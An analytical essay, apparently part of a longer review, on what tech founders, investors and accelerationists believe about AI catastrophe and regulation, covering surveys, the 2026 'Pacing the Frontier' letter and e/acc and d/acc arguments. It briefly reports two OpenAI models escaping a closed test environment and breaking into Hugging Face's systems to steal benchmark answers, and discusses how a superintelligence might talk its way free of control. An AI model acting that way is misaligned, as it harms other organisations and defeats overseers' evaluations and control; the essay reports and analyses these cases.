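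Other people's opinions look like a stronger influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. Conformity could have the same effect. Either way, another possible explanation for low concern is that technology enthusiasts are calm about AI because the people they listen to are calm. A survey could begin to test this by asking respondents whose judgement on AI they trust, then comparing optimists who trust worried experts with those who trust unworried ones.

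## What technology founders and investors think about regulation and AI risk

Technology enthusiasts who take their view of AI from people they trust will often take it from founders, investors and AI executives. These people also have money and political access, so their opinions have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. But they are hard to study, because a poll of 2,000 adults would reach very few technology founders, and those few might be too busy to answer.

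### Surveying people who rarely answer surveys

To survey a small elite, a researcher first needs a sampling frame, a list of its members from which to draw names at random. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) used Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, the final version of which appeared in the American Journal of Political Science in 2019.

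The researchers drew 8,499 founders and chief executives at random and ran small trial surveys on some of them. Before the main survey, they wrote down their hypotheses and how they would test them, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. They sent the main survey to a separate group of 4,245 in the last week of February 2017, and 691 (16%) replied. After they removed people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, 603 remained. Most were millionaires, and together their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion.

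A response rate of 16% is good for this kind of survey, but it still leaves the result very uncertain. Of the founders who replied, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers. The true figure could be anywhere from 13%, if everyone who ignored the survey disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the researcher needs a reason besides the response rate to think that the founders who replied resemble those who didn't.

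Broockman and colleagues compared the two groups on characteristics recorded in the database. Founders whose companies had closed were under-represented, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. Weighting the answers to correct for the known differences didn't change the results, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a dislike of politics.

Among the founders who replied, 75.2% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8% had supported Donald Trump. These party leanings were probably typical at the time, because campaign finance records, which don't depend on survey responses, also showed that technology employees and the industry's richest people had long given more to Democrats. Donations can't confirm the founders' opinions on narrower questions, such as how easy it should be to fire someone.

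In the same week, the researchers also put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, sending extra invitations to the largest donors. These comparison groups were needed to tell whether the founders' opinions were peculiar to founders or common among rich people or Democrats. The comparison with other rich people is the weakest, because only about 70 people in the public sample said they were millionaires.

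### Higher taxes and less regulation

The founders were liberal on most subjects. Some 96% supported same-sex marriage, 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing and 56% wanted more immigration. They also favoured redistribution at their own expense, with 83% supporting higher taxes on people who earn over $1 million a year and 82% supporting universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.

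Regulation was the exception. About 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors. 70% of founders opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On an index of such questions, founders were more conservative than Republicans in the public and close to Republican donors. This combination of views was clearest in a question that asked people to choose among four descriptions of what government should do.

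| Government should… | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Do both | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Regulate tightly but not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |

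These answers don't fit the common picture of Silicon Valley as libertarian. Only 23.5% of founders agreed that they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing but defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. Since about 90% of ordinary Democrats also wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, roughly a third must have endorsed both of these contradictory positions. Many of them probably agreed with whatever statement they were shown, which makes the public a less reliable comparison group on agree-or-disagree questions.

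### Principle or self-interest

Founders have a financial reason to oppose regulation of technology companies. Broockman and colleagues argue that they also have a lasting predisposition in favour of markets and entrepreneurs, which influences their views even where their own money isn't involved.

Their best test was an experiment on surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high. A random half of each group said whether this was fair, and the other half said whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's practice fair and 96% called the florists' fair, compared with 43% and 39% of ordinary Democrats. Founders who were only defending their industry should have been less forgiving of florists, so this is good evidence that their belief in free pricing extends beyond it, although anyone who runs a business has some interest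 in being allowed to set prices.

A second experiment varied the wording of the statement that government regulation "does more harm than good". Each respondent rated one of four versions from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

| Regulation of… | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| The technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
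| The financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| The pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Founders opposed regulating technology more than regulating finance, by 0.78 points. The gap was the same among Democratic donors, so it is weak evidence of self-interest. Many Democrats seem to have thought that banks needed more regulation than technology companies. Founders were also less opposed than ordinary Democrats to regulating banks and drug companies, which is evidence against the idea that they dislike regulation in general. The public's tendency to agree with statements may explain part of this difference.

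The third test avoided that problem by asking whether regulation of six kinds of business should increase, stay the same or decrease. Three were technological (drones, self-driving cars and internet data), and the others were finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by about the same amount for both kinds of business. But on a scale where "increase" scores 0, "stay the same" 0.5 and "decrease" 1, founders averaged about 0.35 on the technological businesses. This means the share who wanted more regulation exceeded the share who wanted less by about 30 percentage points. Founders who dislike regulation in principle can apparently still want more of it for a particular new technology.

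A separate survey of Stanford undergraduates suggests that some of these attitudes form before people have companies to protect. Among computer science students, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, which was close to the founders' share and well above the 39% of biology students. The computer scientists may have been thinking of their future careers, but that wouldn't explain why they sided with the florists. But their views on unions resembled those of other Democrats, so founders may have come to dislike unions through employing people. Broockman still told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*, that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' political views.

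None of these questions measures concern about AI catastrophe, and the survey took place almost six years before ChatGPT appeared. It also covered founders and chief executives, not investors. The predisposition it identified concerns markets and government. A preference for letting florists set their own prices, for example, has nothing to do with optimism about technology. Founders with such views who oppose AI regulation may do so because they expect government to regulate badly, whatever they think of the danger.

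### Other surveys of founders and AI workers

Ferenstein also helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), another survey of founders listed in Crunchbase. In it, 73% of founders wanted government to "err on the side of innovation" with self-driving cars. The alternative was being "overly cautious", which few people would choose whatever they thought of the risks. The write-up doesn't give the number of respondents, and the survey's sponsors were two organisations that bring technology companies and policymakers together, so its percentages deserve less weight than the academic study's.

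The founders surveyed were open to regulation that requires companies to disclose risks. About 72% wanted Congress to override a federal ban on showing customers their genetic risk of disease. Support for giving customers this information rose to 86% if companies had to explain how uncertain the evidence was. Similarly, 65% thought independent contracting was good for workers, but 80% would allow it if companies explained the expected risks and wages. Founders seemed to believe that people can take risks for themselves if they know what those risks are. This principle works for a genetic test, but it doesn't obviously apply to an AI catastrophe, which would also kill people who had never agreed to use AI.

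No survey since 2023 appears to have asked a representative sample of founders or investors how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The closest surveys cover other groups. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest concern. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still worry more about something that is already happening, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously.

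Surveys of well-connected people can also overstate concern. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had chosen participants partly because they shared certain ideas, then had them read memos promoting those ideas before answering. Even if such a group answers honestly, the results depend largely on who was invited. The best current evidence of what founders and investors think is what they say and do in public.

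### Political spending

In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first to fund Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The industry had also broadly opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* cites this opposition as evidence that companies welcome regulation more in public than in practice.

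Election spending is better evidence of what someone wants than an interview, because it costs them money. But it doesn't show why they want it. An investor who thinks catastrophe is impossible could make the same donations as one who simply holds shares in AI companies.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In June 2026 Anthropic said that its AI models were increasingly able to design their own successors and that the world should have the option to slow or pause development (Semafor, *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*).

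The following month, employees of several competing companies made a similar request in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day the statement came out.

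The letter followed an internal test in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Even so, the letter asks for less than many headlines implied. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause.

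The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would voluntarily design the mechanisms before government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the governance tools wouldn't become excessive. People can evidently be suspicious of regulation, as Broockman's founders were, and still worry enough about losing control of AI to sign.

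The signatories are not a representative sample of AI company employees. In a copy of the list made on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the total, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. Employees who didn't sign may have been unconcerned, afraid for their jobs or away from work. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names from the public list. The letter was for employees of AI companies, so it provides very little evidence of what investors think.

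The signatures do show that some of the people who run these companies are concerned. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. These people have spent their careers building technology, so they are unlikely to be hostile to it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further, arguing in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and much the same access as its own risk assessors. He argued that slowing the whole industry would require coordination between companies and eventually between countries.

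Amodei is optimistic about technology but also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. In a post quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance". In the same post, he warned of "catastrophic damage" and of losing control of AI systems.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators similar access. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described him in July as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. He called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities. If his account is accurate, the incident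 changed his position on pace within weeks, which a lasting attitude to technology can't explain.

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right". He has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20% and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he launched his AI company that same year. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported parts of the proposal, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

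Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. In a post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argued that each company already has good reasons to make its models safe, because customers won't use an AI agent that ignores their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed him closer to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

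Zuckerberg didn't say that the danger was negligible. He supported independent evaluators and said that companies should put most of their computing power into products for people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether competition will make companies careful enough. His argument that it will is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for a catastrophe, since no company could pay damages after one, and for accidents before a model goes on sale. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer could have rejected it.

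### Sincere and strategic readings

All these executives have money at stake, as critics pointed out. The investor David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, and said that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Huang had suggested a few days earlier that AI laboratories were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for exemptions from competition law and called the leading companies a cartel. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. A general slowdown might also help whichever companies were ahead when it began.

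The critics have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that customers would need less urgently in a slowdown, and Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticised. Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, also has an interest, because Anthropic rents a large amount of data-centre capacity from him, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes. A motive doesn't settle whether someone believes what he says or whether it is true.

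An executive's statement is stronger evidence of his beliefs if he would be unlikely to make it without believing it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive is worried about catastrophe. Worried executives issue warnings 80% of the time, and unworried ones 40% of the time because warnings bring attention and influence. Hearing a warning should then raise the observer's estimate to 67% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). If the warning has a drawback that only 10% of unworried executives would accept, but worried executives still issue it 80% of the time, the estimate should rise to 89% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)).

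By that standard, a post on X agreeing with a rival is weak evidence. OpenAI's pause of more than two weeks in training its most capable model is stronger evidence, as is an open invitation to evaluators who may find something embarrassing. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, though a company can have many reasons to postpone going public. Amodei had earlier named AI companies as a source of risk in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January. He admitted this was awkward for someone in his position, and the warning gives politicians a reason to restrict his own company.

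*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* argues that private conversations and older statements by the founders of AI companies also suggest that their fear of extinction is genuine. It adds that most heads of the big technology companies play the danger down, and that even worried leaders such as Altman began to do so as pressure from investors and regulators grew. If talk of extinction were mainly good for business, one would expect them to play the danger up.

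Sacks's challenge has a reasonable answer. The laboratories may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff while its rivals built the same systems. An executive can therefore be afraid of AI and still build it. But an executive who isn't afraid can use the same excuse, and the only way to tell the two apart would be a verifiable agreement that required every company to give something up.

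What founders say about AI risk can be both sincere and strategic. A founder may believe that AI could kill everyone and that his own company is the safest one to build it, and favour rules that happen to suit that company. An anonymous survey would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate the risk or play it down. Broockman and colleagues showed that hundreds of founders will answer one. A new survey could ask them for the probability of an AI catastrophe separately from their views on regulation.

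## What accelerationists believe and how it differs from public optimism

The best-known accelerationists have written about their beliefs at length. Their texts show which beliefs go together and which are relevant to an AI catastrophe, though they can't prove that the writers are sincere.

Effective accelerationism began in May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it to approval, criticism and bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. Verdon recalled in an online discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023) that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives". By his account, they already dismissed AI safety when they formed the movement, so its doctrines can't be their only reason for dismissing it.

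Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the fullest early statement that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that life arose because matter tends to arrange itself to capture useful energy and turn it into entropy, or roughly, disorder. In their view, intelligence helps living things find more energy, and companies and states are larger organisms that do the same. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to the most useful of these organisms. They conclude that people should speed the process up.

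Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 are more conventional. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) answered five common fears about AI. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) widened the argument to technology, markets and energy, endorsed accelerationism by name, and listed Jezos and bayeslord as "patron saints". He has shown no sign of retreating from it. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

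Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", an essay of about 10,000 words, according to Fortune (2023). He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them, which he called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) is a translation of a follow-up.

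### Six premises

Most of the accelerationist case rests on six premises, which the writers do not all share.

| Premise | Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen | Buterin | Bearing on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology solves most problems | Yes | Yes, all material problems | Mostly, but AI may be an exception | Lowers the probability, if solutions come in time |
| Markets correct errors better than regulators do | Yes | Yes | In part | Lowers the probability, if people survive the errors |
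| AI has no will of its own | No, they expect conscious machines | Yes | No, AI is a new type of mind | Lowers the probability of one kind of catastrophe |
| Delay costs lives | Delay forfeits large benefits | Yes | Yes | Raises the cost of prevention |
| The growth of intelligence is good in itself | Yes | Mainly as a means | No, people should keep control | Changes what counts as a loss |
| Warnings serve those who gain from regulation | Critics want control | Yes | No, but he distrusts plans that centralise power | Weakens warnings as evidence |

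Accelerationists don't share a single reason for low concern about AI, and Andreessen's and Verdon's reasons are nearly opposite. Andreessen thinks a machine can't want anything, while Verdon and his co-author expect machines to become conscious and outgrow their makers, and welcome it. A survey that measured only how worried people are would miss this difference.

### Premises that make a catastrophe seem unlikely

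Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He cites starvation, which led to the Green Revolution, and pandemics, which led to vaccines. In both cases people suffered from the problem before anyone solved it, but after an extinction nobody would be left to solve it. People have also solved some problems by giving up a technology. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, mentions asbestos and the CFCs once used in refrigerators.

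Andreessen's best reply, in his earlier essay, is to use AI to defend against harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before they occur. This is sensible, but it prevents catastrophe only if defence keeps up with attack, and the history of vaccines can't show whether it will.

Andreessen's case for markets relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can have it. Sellers who get things wrong lose their customers and have to change. Jezos and bayeslord add a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. On this view, the best methods spread when companies try many different things, and regulation slows civilisation's adaptation by reducing that variety.

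However, selection works by letting bad variants fail, which is acceptable only if everyone else survives the failure. More AI companies would mean more learning, but also a higher chance of an accident that kills everyone. If each company independently had a 0.1% chance per year of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 1% with 10 companies and about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) with 100.

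Buterin doubts that competition will last. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he sees many markets as natural monopolies and fears AI will become one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained that a company with a 10% lead keeps that lead if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, but if the growth rate rises as the systems improve, the lead widens and the company may end up far ahead of everyone.

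Accelerationists can answer that regulators also make mistakes, and that these affect everyone they regulate. Jezos and bayeslord argue that officials work from models far too simple for the systems they try to control. Buterin partly agrees, citing the World Health Organization's long refusal to accept that Covid was airborne. This is a good argument against trusting a single regulator, but it doesn't show that a hundred competing companies are any safer.

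The premise most directly relevant to catastrophe is that AI has no will. Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals their drives, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster.

However, a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue an aim. A chess program steers towards checkmate whether or not it wants to win, and its opponent loses either way. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the damage did not depend on whether they had wanted anything. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs adds that Andreessen changes his account of AI to suit the argument. AI is infinitely patient and compassionate when it is tutoring children, but only code when someone suggests that it could be dangerous. Jacobs also doubts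 that people control AI as fully as Andreessen claims, since nobody designed chatbots to invent court rulings. (Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so his quarrel is with the reasoning.)

Andreessen replies that people who believe AI is dangerous have no testable hypothesis. It is fair to ask for one. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together sceptics and worried experts, who made a start by looking for events that would change their minds. But Andreessen doesn't name any behaviour that would persuade him that an AI had goals, so he doesn't offer a testable hypothesis either.

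Even if Andreessen is right that AI has no will, people could still use it to destroy humanity. Suppose someone gives an 8% chance to AI destroying humanity on its own initiative and a separate 4% chance to people using AI to do it. If he persuades her, her total should fall from 12% to 4%. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do bad things, but answers that those acts are already crimes and that AI can help prevent them. Prevention could work, but the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to die in the attack.

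### Premises that change the stakes

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Even if he is right about the deaths, that doesn't change how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so he may still be wrong to oppose slowing it.

Suppose that delaying AI by a year means that 6 million people die whom it would have saved. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Counting only people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

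6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075

or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would have saved ten times as many people, the threshold is 0.75 points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for even less. A person can therefore agree that delay is deadly and favour it anyway, provided she thinks that the danger is considerable and that the extra time would reduce it.

The strongest accelerationist argument against delaying AI is that the extra time wouldn't reduce the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. If America's delay only allowed China to catch up, it would lead to deaths and might make the world less safe. This argument is a prediction about how rival governments and companies would behave, and people can accept or reject it whatever they think of technology in general.

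Because Jezos and bayeslord believe the growth of intelligence is good in itself, they want to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and they declare no particular allegiance to biological life. They don't call for anyone's death, but they think intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

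One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Nature's tendency to do something is not a reason to want it. A forest fire also turns useful energy into entropy, but that isn't a reason to start one.

Accelerationists could stop appealing to physics and argue only that the lives of conscious machines would be worth having. That position is more serious, but it depends on the machines being conscious. Jezos and bayeslord claim, without evidence, that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. If they are wrong, the future could contain a great deal of intelligence and nobody to enjoy it. Either way, the people whom the machines displaced would have lost everything.

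This premise can also make poll results misleading. Someone who holds it might put the chance that machines replace humanity at 50% and truthfully say that this doesn't worry her. Pollsters would count her as highly concerned if they asked about probability, but as unconcerned if they asked about worry. Andreessen would not answer this way, because he insists that machines work for people.

He borrows an idea from economics to describe the people who warn about AI. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. In the AI debate, he argues, the Baptists sincerely expect disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He adds that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities or campaign groups pay them to spread alarm, and that others belong to something like an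 apocalyptic cult.

Andreessen has a financial motive of his own, because his firm invests in AI and he profits when people are reassured about it. Jacobs followed one of his links to people supposedly paid to attack AI and found Stanford researchers who had described many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough. The premise is stronger as an argument about regulation, though. He points out that the largest American banks grew larger after the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, and says that the bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could accept all of that and conclude that the rules need careful drafting.

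### How Buterin combines optimism with fear of extinction

Buterin's faith in technology is nearly as strong as Andreessen's. In the passages Nielsen quotes, Buterin says that technology does massively more good than harm wherever people can measure both, and that even a decade's delay is extremely harmful. He supports this with figures on child mortality, among other things, and he is uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down.

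He makes an exception of AI because he thinks other technologies are tools, whereas AI is a new type of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species. The good record of earlier tools is therefore poor evidence about AI. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, an adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting him free, and a superintelligent machine might free itself from its owners in much the same way. Competition would also push societies to give up control, since those that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control.

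Nielsen mostly sympathises, but objects that chess computers have been far better than people for years and show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example is limited because a chess program can't act outside the game. Buterin also admits that the route to extinction is a speculative story with several steps and deserves some wariness. But he has other fears that don't depend on it. For example, a dictator with a robot army would no longer need soldiers willing to obey.

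His example shows that someone can believe that technology brings benefits and that delaying it does harm, distrust central power, and still take the risk of extinction seriously, though one example can't establish how common this combination is. He differs from Andreessen mainly in what he believes AI is.

Buterin's remedy follows from the same mixture of views. He wants more technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't require anyone to give more power to a central authority. He imagines an epidemic in 2042 in which pocket sensors detect a new virus, instructions for making vaccines are openly available, and most buildings have air filters. About 60% of people take simple precautions, each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies away without any government ordering people to stay at home.

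Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build the defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous technologies as well. Buterin accepted this and first proposed making people legally liable for harm, starting with the users of AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, which Bitcoinist quotes him as calling a "soft pause" button. The most powerful AI hardware would run only with three signatures a week from international bodies, at least one of them non-military. BeInCrypto reports that he acknowledged such measures were stopgaps.

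An accelerationist could fairly object that this resembles the central control Buterin dislikes, since bodies able to switch off most of the world's computing power would be very powerful. Requiring several signatures reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. Buterin also has little trust in regulators in general. He thinks California's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train, was too closely tied to the technology of its time, because the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained an advanced model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from any safety law, although he considers militaries the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

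### What mass surveys ask

Most of these beliefs have no close equivalent in surveys of the public.

| Premise | Closest survey question | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Technology solves most problems | Is the world better off because of science and technology? Does science let us overcome almost any problem? | Direct |
| Markets correct errors better than regulators do | Does government regulation do more harm than good? | Partial |
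| AI has no will of its own | How likely is AI to escape human control, or to see humans as a threat? | Partial |
| Delay costs lives | Questions about precaution ask whether to wait, but leave out what waiting costs | None |
| The growth of intelligence is good in itself | – | None |
| Warnings serve those who gain from regulation | – | None |

Even the World Values Survey's better-off question, the most direct match, measures accelerationist belief only loosely. Someone can answer 9 because she is grateful for antibiotics and washing machines, without believing that technology can solve every material problem. Andreessen, who calls fear of AI superstitious, and Buterin, who wants an emergency brake on it, would presumably both score near the top, so the question can't distinguish their views.

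The partial matches have other gaps. A person may think regulation is generally harmful without trusting markets to prevent a disaster. Palm and colleagues' item on letting Silicon Valley innovate is closer to the premise about markets, but it makes that freedom conditional on planning for side effects. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to escape control may believe that it has no goals, or that engineers will contain any goals it has. The techno-skepticism scale includes a statement about motives, but it concerns people who profit from technology, whereas Andreessen suspects people who profit from criticising it.

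Existing polls can at least put an upper limit on how many people might be accelerationists. More than half of the EU's technology optimists in the 2024 Eurobarometer must have agreed that science makes our ways of life change too fast, which an accelerationist would be unlikely to agree with. Counting only people who also hold other accelerationist beliefs would reduce the number further.

The public and the manifesto writers also have different relationships to technology. Nielsen regards effective altruism, e/acc, d/acc and progress studies as versions of the same technocratic capitalism. He observes that people may benefit enormously from technology and still experience it as something done to them. A patient who is glad to have a new drug has no particular reason to want the pharmaceutical industry to move faster, but an investor in the company that makes it probably does.

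### Why the beliefs come as a package among elites

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse explained why such packages are more common among elites. He called a set of beliefs constrained if knowing that someone holds one of them helps you predict the others. For example, a politician's beliefs are highly constrained if her view of taxes is a good guide to her view of foreign aid. Converse found much more constraint among American candidates for Congress than among the general public.

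Constraint strongly affects how many people hold a whole package. Suppose 60% of a population accepts each of the six premises. If the premises are unrelated, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, accept all six. Now suppose 60% accept the first premise, and 90% of those who have accepted every premise so far also accept the next. Then 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 35%, accept all six. Polls on the separate premises could look similar in the two populations, even though accelerationists would be much more common in the second.

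The premises don't logically imply one another. Nothing about vaccines implies that Hayek was right about planning or that AI lacks goals. Converse thought that a few people put such packages of beliefs together and that others learn them whole, along with the reasons why the parts supposedly belong together. People who follow politics or ideas closely meet the whole package, while most others meet only pieces. Andreessen's manifesto, for example, combines nuclear power, free markets, population growth and AI in one creed, and ends with more than fifty names for readers to study, from Ada Lovelace to Milton Friedman. A nurse who is optimistic about medicine may never have needed an opinion on most of these subjects.

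Evidence from the public fits Converse's account fairly well. Optimism about science and technology only weakly predicted opinions of AI, a closely related subject, even in the secular countries of the World Values Survey, where the link was strongest. Such optimism is probably even more weakly linked to views of market competition or machine consciousness.

However, Brauner and colleagues found that the German public's ratings of AI's risks and benefits were more closely related than experts' ratings were. Laypeople can rate both from a single feeling about AI, so strong constraint between two judgements of the same thing doesn't require an ideology. Converse was concerned with beliefs about different subjects, which a single feeling is less likely to determine.

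Elites don't necessarily accept all of these beliefs either. Most of the founders Broockman and colleagues surveyed favoured redistribution, while Andreessen writes that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter who calls himself a radical libertarian at heart admits he is more moderate in practice. Manifestos exaggerate how closely these beliefs go together because their writers choose to present a complete system, and a survey of their readers would probably find that many accept only some of the beliefs.

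No representative survey seems to have asked people whether they have heard of accelerationism or support it, and podcasts and memes can't replace one. The investor Joe Lonsdale says e/acc gained popularity through viral memes, but people share memes because they are funny, and a few very active accounts can make a movement look large.

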